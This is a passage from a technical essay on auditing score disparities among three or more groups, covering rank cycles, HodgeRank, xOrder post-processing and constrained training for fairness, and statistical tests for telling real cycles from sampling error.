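Majority votes on these ballots reproduce the win probabilities, such as 24 of 45 for a over b. The Borda count, which awards two points for first place and one for second, gives the same ranking as pseudo-ranks. Equal numbers of the ballots "a, b, c", "b, c, a" and "c, a, b" give every group the same Borda score but produce a cycle in the majority votes. Any conflict between the pairwise results and the Borda count therefore comes from such ballots.

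Other ways of scoring the ballots give other rankings. Group b's member is highest on 20 ballots, c's on 13 and a's on 12. But b's member is also lowest on 20, a's on 13 and c's on 12. A test that counts first places, such as one V. P. Bhapkar proposed in 1961, would therefore rank b first, while a test that counts last places would rank it last.

Merging data can also change the order. *The Lack of Consistency for Statistical Decision Procedures* (Haunsperger and Saari, 1991) compares three machines using two small datasets, each with two measurements per machine. In both datasets the first machine has the highest total rank, with 8 points to the third's 7 and the second's 6. In the combined data the third machine has the highest total, with 30 points to 26 and 22. Likewise, one group could have the highest mean rank at each of a bank's two branches, while another has the highest in the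 bank as a whole. Pseudo-ranks wouldn't help in the machine example, because the groups are all the same size. Average scores can't conflict in this way if each group splits between the branches in the same proportions.

### Counting the groups beaten

Another way to get one number per group is to count how many other groups it is ahead of, which voting theorists call Copeland's method. A dominant group always comes first. In the three-group example, each group is ahead of one other, so all three tie.

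The counts do not reflect the size of each lead. A lead of one pair in 15 counts as much as a complete separation, and a small change in the scores can turn a loss into a win. The counts also depend on which groups are included. The first of Efron's four dice beats the second, but when all four are compared, the first has one win and the second has one win and one draw.

The counts do contain one useful piece of information that pooled scores lack, the exact number of three-group cycles. In any set of three groups without a cycle or a draw, exactly one group beats both of the others. A group with $k_i$ wins is that group in $k_i(k_i-1)/2$ sets of three. With $K$ groups and no draws, the number of three-group cycles is therefore

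$$\frac{K(K-1)(K-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{k_i(k_i-1)}{2}$$

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an equivalent formula from earlier work by Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith. With ten groups, there are no cycles if the win counts run from nine down to zero. The number of cycles is highest when five groups have five wins each and the other five have four, which makes 40 of the 120 sets of three groups cyclic. An auditor who publishes only the ten counts therefore reveals how many three-group cycles there are, but not which groups form them.

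### Splitting the gaps into a ranking and a cycle

Jiang and colleagues offer a way to use a single ranking without hiding how badly it fits. Their method, known as HodgeRank, gives each group a number $s_i$ so that the differences between these numbers come as close as possible to the signed gaps. It chooses the numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\bigl(G(i,j) - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight given to each comparison. The differences $s_i - s_j$ form the ranking part of the gaps, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues regard the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is small, the ranking accounts for most of the gaps. If it is large, the data have no good overall ranking.

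When every pair has the same weight, each group's number is simply the average of its signed gaps, counting zero for the gap with itself. In the three-group example the numbers are −2/135 for a, 0 for b and 2/135 for c. These give the same order as pseudo-ranks, and in fact each number is twice the pseudo-rank score minus one. The gaps split as follows, in units of 1/135:

| Comparison | Signed gap | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
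|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 9 | −2 | 11 |
| b over c | 9 | −2 | 11 |
| c over a | 15 | 4 | 11 |

Summed over the three comparisons, the squares of the two parts equal the squares of the gaps, so each part has a definite share of the total. The ranking part contributes 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 of the 387, or about 6%, and the cyclic part contributes 3 × 121 = 363, or about 94%. The ranking c, b, a also reverses two of the three comparisons.

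The split can distinguish cases that have the same maximum pairwise gap. In the changed version of the example, where gaps of the same sizes fit the order c, b, a, the cyclic share is below 1%.

The 94% depends on equal weights. Jiang and colleagues usually weight each pair by the number of comparisons behind it, here 15, 15 and 9. With those weights, each group's extra wins over one rival cancel its extra losses to the other, so all three numbers are zero and the cyclic part accounts for 100%. The ordinary pooled ranks show the same parity but leave out the cycle, which HodgeRank reports.

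The cyclic part can be large even when there is no cycle. With equal weights, it accounts for 43% of the squared gaps between groups W, X, Y and Z, although these groups have a consistent order. One number per group can fit the signed gaps exactly only if they add up to zero around every loop, and these gaps don't.

For three groups with equal weights, the share is often enough to settle the matter. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the signed gaps of A over B, B over C, and C over A, then the cyclic share is

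$$\frac{(x+y+z)^2}{3(x^2+y^2+z^2)}$$

In a cycle, all three gaps have the same sign, which makes the share larger than one third, so a share below that rules out a cycle. Without a cycle, the share can't exceed two thirds, so a share above that proves there is one. Between these values, the auditor has to check the signs. For example, the earlier cycle with gaps of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.031 has a share of only 37%, because one gap is much larger than the other two.

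With many groups, the location of the cyclic part matters as well as its size. Jiang and colleagues give the example of diners who have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second set to the first. A ranking of all six foods is then reliable between the two sets but not within them. An audit could find the same pattern, with several groups in a cycle near the top and another group clearly behind all of them.

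### The dispute over cycles

Statisticians disagree about whether a cycle shows a problem with the method. According to Demler and Demler, Lumley and Gillen see non-transitivity as a theoretical flaw and advise against non-transitive statistics wherever the lack of an order could cause difficulties. An auditor who followed this advice would compare means, medians or selection rates instead. The ranking would then have no cycles, but it would depend on which summary the auditor picked. Lumley accepts this and acknowledges that the choice of summary isn't value-free.

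Brunner and colleagues try to repair rank methods instead of abandoning them. Their pseudo-ranks no longer depend on sample sizes, which was the problem they set out to solve, but the cycle remains. Their three dice have exactly equal pseudo-ranks, yet each die still beats the next seven times in twelve. Brunner and colleagues don't recommend going back to pairwise rankings, which they think would only cause new problems. However, an auditor who relied on pseudo-ranks alone in such a case would miss a pairwise gap of 1/6.

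Demler and Demler read a cycle as the absence of a clear winner and want researchers to report it. They also point to biology, where some researchers think that cycles among strains of bacteria prevent any one strain from taking over. Demler and Demler go too far when they treat a cycle as a sign that the comparisons are weak, because only one comparison in the cycle has to be weak.

People disagree partly because they have different decisions to make. A doctor must choose one treatment, and a cycle among three treatments doesn't show which to choose, so Lumley and Gillen's advice to find another measure makes sense. An auditor often doesn't need to choose a winner. If the auditor wants to know whether any group does badly against another, the signed gaps show this with or without a cycle, and reporting them seems better than replacing them.

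An organisation that has to decide which group to help first needs a ranking. It would do better to rank groups by a number that reflects the harm, such as the average interest rate each group pays, than by pooled ranks, which can put the groups in a different order when someone redraws the categories.

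## Adjusting scores when no group is the most advantaged

An organisation that finds a gap between two groups can try to close it by changing the scores. Many methods start from the disadvantaged group, but in a three-group cycle each group is ahead of one other group and behind the third.

### Choosing whom to adjust

Kallus and Zhou adjust scores by leaving the advantaged group alone and passing each score $x$ in the disadvantaged group through a logistic function:

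$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha x+\beta)}}$$

Kallus and Zhou fix β at −2, try values of α from 0 to 5, and keep the one with the smallest xAUC disparity. In all four tests, the two xAUCs were within 0.01 of each other after the adjustment. The overall AUC changed little, though the advantaged group's xAUC fell. They present this as an illustration of how much distortion equal xAUCs would require, not as a recommendation.

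Later methods make the same choice. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) moves the top scores of the disadvantaged group towards those of the advantaged group. It defines the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower xAUC, whose positives outscore the other group's negatives less often than the other group's positives outscore its negatives. With three groups, xAUC disparities can form a cycle, in which case no group meets this definition. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the original ranking to determine which group counts as protected, but considers only two groups.

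Raising a group's scores never turns one of its wins into a loss, so it can help the group against the rival ahead of it, while the group's lead over the rival behind it stays the same or grows. In the three-group example, a is behind c and ahead of b. If a's lowest score rises from 0.61 to 0.68, it ties with c's lowest score, which makes the two groups level. The lead over b stays at eight pairs to seven because b has no member between 0.61 and 0.68. If the same score rises to 0.705 instead, a leads b by nine pairs to six and c by six to three, which makes it the dominant group.

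Groups b and c face the same trade-off. Lowering a group's scores reverses it, because reducing the group's lead over one of the others also puts it further behind the third.

Cui and colleagues adapt the logistic method to three groups by keeping a's scores and adjusting b's and then c's. With β fixed, this leaves two values of α to adjust for three pairwise gaps. With ten groups, there would be nine values for 45 gaps. Increasing the last group's α can only raise its win probabilities against all the others, so there may be no value that balances it against each of them.

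Adjusting members' scores individually can still close all the gaps. In the example, raising a's 0.61 to 0.68, b's 0.70 to 0.71 and c's 0.79 to 0.80 lifts one member of each group just enough to tie with someone in the group ahead. Every win probability is then exactly one half, and no group had to be treated as the disadvantaged one.

### How xOrder works

Cui and colleagues' method, xOrder, is a post-processing method: it adjusts a finished ranking by changing the order of people directly. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) contrasts post-processing with in-processing, which builds the fairness conditions into the ranking method and may leave fewer possible solutions.

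xOrder keeps the order within each group, so it only has to decide how to interleave the groups. Groups a and b, with three and five members, can interleave in 56 ways. Using past data with known outcomes, xOrder looks for the order that maximises

$$\text{AUC} - \lambda \times \text{disparity}$$

where λ sets the weight on fairness and the disparity can be the pairwise gap, the xAUC disparity or the PRF disparity. The AUC matters because many orders are equally fair. Cui and colleagues give an example with nine people and an initial xAUC disparity of 0.75. Two different rearrangements both reduce it to zero, but one has an AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

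Trying every order would take too long for large groups, so xOrder uses dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems. It fills in a grid in which cell $(i, j)$ holds the best order found for the top $i$ members of a and the top $j$ members of b. The last person in that order must be either a's $i$-th member or b's $j$-th. xOrder takes the orders in cells $(i-1, j)$ and $(i, j-1)$, adds the missing person to the end of each, and keeps the one with the higher value. When it calculates these values, it treats everyone not yet placed as ranked lower. For two groups of $N$ people each, this takes about $N^2$ steps.

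When λ is zero, xOrder's result is guaranteed to have the highest possible AUC. The AUC adds up results from separate pairs, so a new person's contribution depends only on how many members of the other group are already above them. The size of the disparity doesn't add up in this way, because people further down can cancel an imbalance near the top. With a positive λ, xOrder may therefore miss the best order. However, Cui and colleagues prove that as λ grows without limit, the pairwise gap falls to at most one divided by the size of the smaller group.

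To score new people, xOrder keeps a's scores and spaces b's members evenly between their neighbours from a. If two members of b fall between members of a with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, they get 0.7 and 0.6. xOrder then interpolates between these adjusted scores to score new members of b. If people in b who used to score 0.8 and 0.5 now score 0.7 and 0.4, a new member with an original score of 0.6 gets 0.5.

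Cui and colleagues call b the disadvantaged group here, but the label only determines which group's scores change. The objective treats both groups alike, so in a cycle xOrder could keep any one group's scores and change the others'.

### From two groups to many

For three groups, Cui and colleagues replace the disparity in the objective with the largest disparity between any pair of groups. The grid becomes a block, and at each point the next person can come from a, b or c. In the three-group example, the block's 96 cells cover 9,240 possible orders. The number of steps grows as $N^3$ for three groups, and each further group multiplies it by about $N$. Three groups of 1,000 people each need about a billion steps, and four groups need about a trillion.

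Cui and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper, iterative version. It first interleaves a and b, then treats the merged list as a single group and interleaves c with it. For $K$ groups the work is

$$N^2 + 2N^2 + \dots + (K-1)N^2 = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}N^2$$

which is of order $K^2N^2$. Three groups of 1,000 now need about three million steps.

The saving has a drawback, because the second step balances c against a and b combined, not against each separately. In the three-group example, a and b are already as close as they can be with 15 pairs and no ties, and c is exactly level with the two combined. If the disparity is measured by the pairwise gap, neither step can remove any more unfairness, although c and a are still 1/9 apart.

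Much larger gaps can remain. Take three groups of ten people, built like the iron bars:

- In X, seven people score 4 and three score 1.
- In Y, seven people score 2 and three score 5.
- Everyone in Z scores 3.

Suppose the iterative version merges X and Y first. Y leads X by only 0.02, and Z is exactly level with the merged group. But X outscores Z in 70% of pairs, and Z outscores Y in 70%, so merging hides two pairwise gaps of 0.40. When the groups are equal in size and both steps end at exact parity, Trybuła's condition limits such hidden gaps to about 0.41.

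The result also depends on the order of merging. Starting with X and Z would expose a gap of 0.40 in the first step.

One possible fix is to keep the merged list but penalise the larger of c's gaps with a and with b. Some order always closes both gaps, or nearly does. Putting half of c above everyone else and half below achieves this, but usually reduces accuracy a lot. Whatever the method, calculating every pairwise gap at the end takes far less time than the reordering and would reveal the problem.

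### Tests with three, five and ten age groups

Cui and colleagues tested xOrder on two standard datasets with three age groups (up to 25, 25 to 40, and 40 or over). Adult covers 30,162 people, and the outcome is an income of at least \$50,000. Their version of COMPAS covers 6,167 defendants, and the outcome is not reoffending within two years. They trained a linear model on 70% of each dataset, tested the adjusted scores on the rest, and averaged the results of ten repetitions.

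Before any adjustment, the maximum pairwise gap on Adult was 0.75. Cui and colleagues plot the results after adjustment but don't list the values. They describe xOrder as equal to or better than the adapted logistic method, the only other method in this test, on both fairness and AUC. They excluded Beutel and colleagues' method, which adds a penalty during training, because they said it can't handle several groups, yet they ran it with five and ten groups in a later test.

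Cui and colleagues report no cycle in these data, but their results couldn't have shown one because the maximum omits the direction of each gap. A cycle in the original Adult scores seems unlikely. A gap of 0.75 means a win probability of 0.875, so a cycle would need at least one other gap below 0.07. Few people under 25 earn \$50,000, so the model probably placed the youngest group behind both of the others, which would rule out a cycle.

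The test with more groups used 127,564 intensive-care stays and predicted deaths in hospital. Iterative xOrder had the lowest disparity with both five and ten age groups, at a similar AUC to its rivals, but it was much slower:

| Age groups | Adapted logistic method | Beutel and colleagues' penalty | Iterative xOrder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 seconds | 304 seconds | 3,408 seconds |
| 10 | 9 seconds | 430 seconds | 3,339 seconds |

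Adjusting scores for ten groups took no longer than for five because the total number of people was the same. The time is also easy to reduce by learning the adjustment from fewer people. In a two-group test on the same hospital data, using 2,000 evenly spaced people took under a second and worked about as well as using everyone.

If this test again measures disparity as the maximum over all pairs, merging groups apparently did little harm. But age groups may be an easy case. Once xOrder has given two groups similar score distributions, balancing a third against their mixture nearly balances it against each of them. Groups with lopsided distributions of different shapes, which can form cycles, would be a harder test.

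### Constraints on every pair

Narasimhan and colleagues build fairness into the training of the model. For outcomes with two values, their condition for comparisons between groups is

$$\text{xAUC}(i,j) - \text{xAUC}(k,l) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \ne j,\ k \ne l$$

where ε is a small tolerance. All the xAUCs must therefore lie within ε of one another. There are six of them for three groups and 90 for ten. Nobody has to name a disadvantaged group, because the condition applies in both directions. It also limits every xAUC disparity to ε, so only a cycle with very small gaps could remain.

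The training works like a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other puts more weight on whichever constraints the model violates, so no one has to set the weight on each pair of groups by hand. The result is usually a random choice among several scoring functions, and the constraints hold on average over that choice.

These constraints can greatly reduce accuracy. In a simulation with two groups, constraining the two xAUCs reduced the difference between them from 0.28 to 0.01 and the overall AUC from 0.92 to 0.86. Also constraining the two within-group AUCs reduced the overall AUC to 0.75. Three of the four group-level AUCs fell, and the lowest rose from 0.705 to 0.779.

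In a simulation with three groups, Narasimhan and colleagues constrained only each group's average accuracy, which can be equal even when the groups form a cycle. The largest difference between the averages fell from 0.28 to 0.03, but the overall AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.72. Maximising the lowest value among these averages and the overall AUC worked better, with a difference of 0.07 and an AUC of 0.91. The simulation shows that even the looser condition can substantially lower the overall AUC, but it doesn't test whether the stricter one removes cycles.

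Speed may also be an obstacle. Cui and colleagues tried many settings of this method on the hospital data with only two groups, and it hadn't converged after 48 hours.

Wu and colleagues tie every group-level AUC, within or between groups, to the overall AUC. Their condition looks one-sided, because it only forbids a group-level AUC from exceeding the overall one:

$$\text{AUC}(i,j) \le \text{AUC} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

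Here AUC(i,j) compares group i's positives with group j's negatives. The overall AUC is a weighted average of all these values, so if none is above the average, none can be below it. Meeting the condition exactly makes them all equal and removes every xAUC disparity.

Meeting this condition only approximately protects small groups much less. Suppose the group-level AUCs may exceed the overall AUC by up to 0.02. The AUC for a comparison that accounts for 5% of all pairs of positives and negatives could be as much as 0.38 below the overall AUC, because an excess of 0.02 in the other 95% would offset it. An auditor should check for low values as well as high ones, as Wu and colleagues do in their results.

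The method is designed mainly to cope with errors in recorded group membership. It requires the condition to hold for every distribution within a set distance of the recorded one. One test on Adult compared men and women after switching the recorded sex of 10% of the people in the training data. The largest difference between a group-level AUC and the overall AUC was 0.033, compared with 0.079 for a model trained only to maximise AUC. The overall AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.906.

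Most of the experiments use two groups, but one uses four racial groups and a model that detects faked videos of faces. The largest difference from the overall AUC was 0.016, compared with 0.034 for ordinary training, so no xAUC disparity can exceed about 0.032, whether or not the groups form a cycle. The best rival method's largest difference was almost as small, at 0.017, and its overall AUC was higher, at 0.975 against 0.963.

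### Giving every group the same distribution

The simplest way to remove pairwise gaps without regard to outcomes is to give every group the same distribution of scores. Someone who outscores 80% of their own group gets the score that is higher than 80% of the shared distribution. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use the Wasserstein barycentre as the shared distribution, which is as close as possible overall to the groups' original distributions. In the three-group example, the medians are 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69, so the middle member of each group would get 0.70, the average of the three.

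Ignoring ties and rounding, every win probability is then one half, however many groups there are and whether or not they formed a cycle. Selection rates are also equal at every threshold. Identical distributions are sufficient for pairwise parity, as Narasimhan and colleagues point out, but not necessary, as the three small changes to the example showed. An organisation that only wants to remove pairwise gaps may therefore change more scores than it needs to.

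Matching the score distributions keeps the order within each group the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from comparisons between groups. Liu and colleagues compared men and women in 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism diagnoses. Matching the distributions gave a smaller xAUC disparity than their own method but a substantially lower AUC. Their method limits the loss by moving only a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's scores, but it again requires choosing which group to adjust.

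Mapping groups to a shared score distribution can also create a disparity in measures that depend on outcomes, such as xAUC. Suppose a score ranks every positive above every negative, and 60% of group A but only 20% of group B are positives. Both xAUCs are 1. After the mapping, positives fill the top 60% of places in A and the top 20% in B. B's positives still outscore all of A's negatives, but A's positives outscore B's negatives in only 83% of pairs. The mapping removes the pairwise gap but creates an xAUC disparity of 0.17. An organisation that wants equal xAUCs would do better to constrain them directly.

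## Telling a real cycle from sampling error

An organisation that gives every group the same distribution of scores will still find gaps when it scores new people, because samples vary. With three or more groups, the directions of those gaps could form a cycle by chance, so an auditor who finds a cycle needs to know how often chance alone would produce one.

### When all groups share one distribution

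Suppose that three groups have the same continuous distribution of scores and the auditor samples $n$ people from each. Give each person a percentile between 0 and 1, the share of the common distribution with lower scores. If $\bar P_A$ is the average percentile of the people sampled from A, the signed gap in the sample is

$$G(A,B) = 2(\bar P_A - \bar P_B) + e_{AB}$$

where $e_{AB}$ is a small remainder. The part that depends on the averages has a standard deviation of about $0.82/\sqrt{n}$, and the remainder has one of about $0.58/n$. With 100 people per group, these are 0.08 and 0.006.

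The averages alone can't produce a cycle, because they give each group a single number. A cycle needs all three averages to be so close that the remainders decide the comparisons. For three groups of $n$ people each, the chance of a cycle is roughly $0.083/n$, or about one in 1,200 when $n$ is 100. Ten groups of 100 contain 120 sets of three and average 0.1 cycles, so chance alone would produce a three-group cycle in at most one such audit in ten.

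Coelho, Franco and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Central Limit Theorem for Intransitive Dice* that if all groups are drawn from the same continuous distribution, the chance of a cycle of any given length falls to zero as the groups grow. The result also holds for groups of different sizes if they grow in proportion.

A real cycle becomes easier to see as the samples grow. Coelho and colleagues start with dice that form a cycle and make larger random dice by drawing faces from them. The probability that the larger dice form the same cycle approaches 1 as the number of faces grows. If the scores of groups a, b and c describe three large populations, about 46% of samples with 100 people per group would reproduce their cycle, compared with about 97% of samples with 930 per group.

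### Dice with tied averages

Chance cycles become common when something forces the average percentiles to be equal. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (Polymath, 2022) studies this case with dice. Each die has $n$ faces with whole numbers from 1 to $n$, chosen at random from all the sequences that add up to $n(n+1)/2$. With four faces, for example, (1, 1, 4, 4) and (1, 3, 3, 3) both add up to 10, but the first beats the second in eight pairs of faces and loses in six.

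For three random balanced dice with large $n$, learning that A beats B and B beats C barely changes the probability that A beats C. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, all about equally likely, and two of them are cycles, so the probability of a cycle is about 1/4. Hazła and colleagues point out that no other method of drawing three dice independently from the same distribution can produce cycles more often.

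The tie has to be in average percentile rather than average score. The two are equivalent when faces are spread evenly from 1 to $n$, so fixing the total removes the main part of every gap and leaves only the remainders. Hazła and colleagues instead drew faces from other continuous distributions, such as the normal, and kept only dice with equal totals. Cycles then almost never occurred for large $n$, because dice with the same average score still had different average percentiles. The one-in-four result also requires a very close tie, since even with evenly spread faces, cycles become rare once the totals can differ by much more than $n \log n$.

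Comparisons among four balanced dice aren't quite like coin tosses. Coin tosses would give a consistent order 37.5% of the time, but *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) reports about 39% in experiments and proves that the probability stays above 37.5% in a closely related model.

### Near-tied contests and adjusted scores

Elections show a similar effect. Hazła and colleagues consider a large electorate in which each voter independently picks a ranking of the candidates at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three candidates, about 8.8% of such elections have no Condorcet winner, meaning no candidate who beats each of the others head to head. If all the two-way contests are nearly tied, this rises to 25%. With ten candidates, near-ties reduce the chance of a Condorcet winner from 51% to about 2%, and the chance of a consistent order of all ten is then only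 about one in ten million.

"Nearly tied" means that every margin is small compared with the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, the margins have to be well below 1,000 votes.

Adjusting scores towards parity pushes every pairwise gap towards zero, but the election result doesn't imply that this makes cycles likely, because an auditor draws scores from each group independently and real scores needn't behave like random ballots.

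The dice are a closer comparison, but the answer depends on which data the auditor checks. If the auditor uses the same records that the organisation used to adjust the scores, the adjustment may have balanced the groups almost exactly. Cycles among the small gaps that remain wouldn't be surprising, and they wouldn't matter much. Between balanced dice with 1,000 faces, for example, the gaps are typically below 0.001.

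A new sample of people from the same populations is still subject to ordinary sampling error. If the adjustment gave all the groups the same distribution, the chance of a cycle in the new sample is again about $0.083/n$.

Cycles are more likely when groups are at parity but their distributions differ, because a group's average percentile then depends on which other group is used to compute the percentiles. For example, the three small changes that brought groups a, b and c to exact parity left their distributions different. If these adjusted scores describe three large populations and the auditor samples equally from each, about 1.4% of large samples will contain a cycle, regardless of sample size. This is far more than with identical distributions, but far less than 25%.

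### Testing for a gap and testing for a cycle

An auditor can ask whether any two groups differ or whether the groups form a cycle, and the two questions need different tests.

For any two groups, the usual rank test compares the signed gap with its standard deviation under a shared distribution:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_B+1}{3\,n_A n_B}}$$

With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is 0.082, so a two-sided 5% test requires a gap of about 0.16. Each additional pair of groups adds another chance of a false alarm. If all the groups share one distribution, testing every pair at 5% gives at least one false alarm in about 12% of audits with three groups and roughly 60% with ten. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so each of the 45 pairs among ten groups is tested at 0.11%. Less strict corrections exist. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*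 (2024) describes a method by Cherian and Candès that resamples the data to set bounds for many groups at once.

To establish a cycle, the auditor has to show that every lead in it is real. Suppose that exactly half of group X in the earlier example score 4 and the other half score 1. X and Z are then level, Z is ahead of Y by 0.90, and Y is ahead of X by 0.05, so there is no cycle. Yet in about half of all large samples, X will come out slightly ahead of Z and appear to complete one. A highly significant gap between Z and Y is no evidence about whether X is really ahead of Z.

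An auditor can test each lead separately and report a cycle only if all three are significant. Each test can use the full 5% significance level, without a correction for running three tests. If the cycle isn't real, at least one of its leads isn't either, and that lead has at most a 5% chance of passing. The auditor does need a correction when searching many sets of groups. Ten groups, for example, have 240 possible three-group cycles, counting both directions.

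A three-group cycle can't pass this test if each group has 32 or fewer people. The smallest gap in the cycle is at most 0.236, even in a sample, and with groups that small a gap must be larger than 0.236 to be significant at the 5% level, one-sided. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds a similar limit for yes-or-no decisions by calculating how many members of a group of a given size a model must reject before the difference is significant.

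Weak leads take much larger samples to detect. A one-sided 5% test needs about 930 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1/15, such as a's lead over b. Group b's lead over c is the same size, so with 930 people per group the chance of detecting both leads is only about 60%. An 80% chance of confirming the whole cycle takes about 1,290 people per group.

### Grendár's correction

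These figures use the standard deviation for groups that share a distribution. Textbooks usually describe the rank test as a test of whether two distributions are the same. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that it really tests whether the win probability equals one half. David van Dantzig proved in 1951 that large samples reliably lead to rejection only when the win probability differs from one half.

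Grendár illustrates the point with two groups of 1,000 normally distributed scores. Both have a mean of zero, so neither group is ahead, but their standard deviations are 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 simulated samples, the win probability averaged 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.0155. The usual formula underestimates this standard deviation at 0.0129, so an auditor who used it would declare one group ahead in about 10% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

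The correction estimates the variance from the data. For each person in A, the auditor calculates the share of B with lower scores, and does the same for each person in B against A. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the two cumulative distributions, the variance of the estimated win probability is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[F_B(S_A)]}{n_A} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}[F_A(S_B)]}{n_B}$$

This matters especially for cycles, because a cycle can exist only when the groups' distributions have different shapes. The usual formula is therefore wrong in just the cases where a cycle is possible. In the three-group example it understates the variance for a and b by more than a fifth, and the required samples grow accordingly:

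| People per group for an 80% chance of success | Usual variance | Variance for these groups |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a's lead over b | 930 | 1,190 |
| Confirming all three leads | 1,290 | 1,650 |

Grendár's criticism applies more to how people read the test than to the test itself. The usual p-value is valid for testing whether two distributions are identical, but it misleads an auditor who treats a small one as proof that a particular group is ahead. Earlier methods also avoid the assumption of identical distributions, including one by DeLong and colleagues that Kallus and Zhou point to for the xAUC. Grendár's formulas assume continuous scores, so coarse scores with many ties need further care.

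### Why the largest gap comes out too large

Sampling error also inflates the maximum pairwise gap. Even if all the groups share one distribution, some pair in the sample will be furthest apart, and the maximum picks out that pair. When the groups have $n$ people each, the expected maximum is approximately

$$\frac{r_K}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

where $r_K$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $K$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.13 for two draws, 1.69 for three, 2.70 for seven and 3.41 for fourteen.

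| Groups | Expected maximum, 100 people each | Maximum exceeded in 5% of audits, 100 people each | Expected maximum, 1,000 people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.16 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.062 |

A maximum of 0.20 would therefore be good evidence of a disparity with two groups of 100, but with fourteen groups of that size, an auditor should expect it even if their distributions are identical. The maximum of 1/9 in the three-group example would also be unremarkable with groups of 100, because three such groups with identical distributions would exceed it in about 36% of audits.

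An organisation that splits its groups more finely tends to report a larger maximum even when there is no real cycle. Lum and colleagues warn of the same problem when an auditor compares disparities by age with disparities by language. The attribute with more categories can look worse even when the true disparities are equal.

Lum and colleagues don't try to correct the maximum. They replace it with the variance of the groups' results, because its bias has a simple formula. If $Y_k$ is the measured result for group $k$, such as an error rate, and $\hat\sigma_k$ is its standard error, the corrected variance is

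$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

The part after the minus sign is the variance that sampling error adds on average.

Putting an interval around this estimate is harder. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the data many times and recalculates the result. But the data already contain sampling error, and every new draw adds more, so subtracting it once isn't enough. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract about twice as much from each bootstrap result. They tested this on 100 simulated groups with an average of 50 people each, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

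| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. In the Adult income data, Lum and colleagues compared how often a model correctly identified high earners across racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

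This method needs one result per group, so it doesn't transfer directly to pairwise gaps, which share groups. The same idea works for a single pair the auditor chose in advance. If two groups of 100 have a gap of 0.10, the squared gap is 0.0100. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0067 leaves 0.0033, and the square root gives a corrected gap of about 0.06. This correction would be too small for the widest of many pairs, because the auditor selected that pair for being wide.

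*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates all the groups' results together, so the estimate for a small group also uses data from related groups. It reports that this is considerably more accurate for small groups than estimating each group separately. The method requires a model of how the groups are related, which an auditor has to justify.

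Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest comparing each gap with the smallest gap the data could reliably detect. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patient records with 16 diseases and 15 ways of dividing patients into groups. The rank correlation between the size of a gap and how often it was significant was 0.56. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable size raised the correlation to 0.78. For the pairwise gap, the minimum detectable size in a one-sided 5% test with 80% power is about 0.20 with 100 people per group and 0.064 with 1,000.

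*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing each gap with its confidence interval, the group sizes and the minimum detectable effect. It also recommends classifying a group without a significant result as unresolved, not as fairly treated. The same advice would suit cycles. If the signs of three gaps form a cycle but one of the gaps isn't significant, the auditor hasn't established either a cycle or a ranking.

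### The cycle in the clinical trial

The best real example seems to be a trial of 25,871 people in which Demler and Demler found a cycle in survival times. Its four arms, A, B, C and D, each had about 6,470 participants. The win ratio is the number of pairs an arm wins divided by the number it loses. By this measure, A was ahead of B (1.0005), B of C (1.0105), C of D (1.0346), and D of A (1.0230).

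None of these leads is convincing. Demler and Demler acknowledge that the leads are very weak but give no confidence intervals. Even if the trial had followed every participant until death, the win probabilities would have a standard deviation of about 0.005 under a shared distribution. The lead of C over D would then be 1.7 standard deviations from zero, and the other three between 0 and 1.1. Confirming a lead as small as A's over B would take about 66 million people per arm.

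The real uncertainty is larger, because a pair has no winner if neither participant dies during the trial. If 5% of participants had died, the standard deviation of each win ratio would be about 0.08, more than twice the largest lead.

But sampling error is a poor explanation for the cycle as a whole. If the groups shared a distribution, the three signed gaps around a loop would almost cancel, leaving only the small remainders. With arms of this size and complete follow-up, the gaps would typically sum to about 0.00015. The gaps of A over C, C over D and D over A, which also form a cycle, sum to 0.034, more than 200 times as much.

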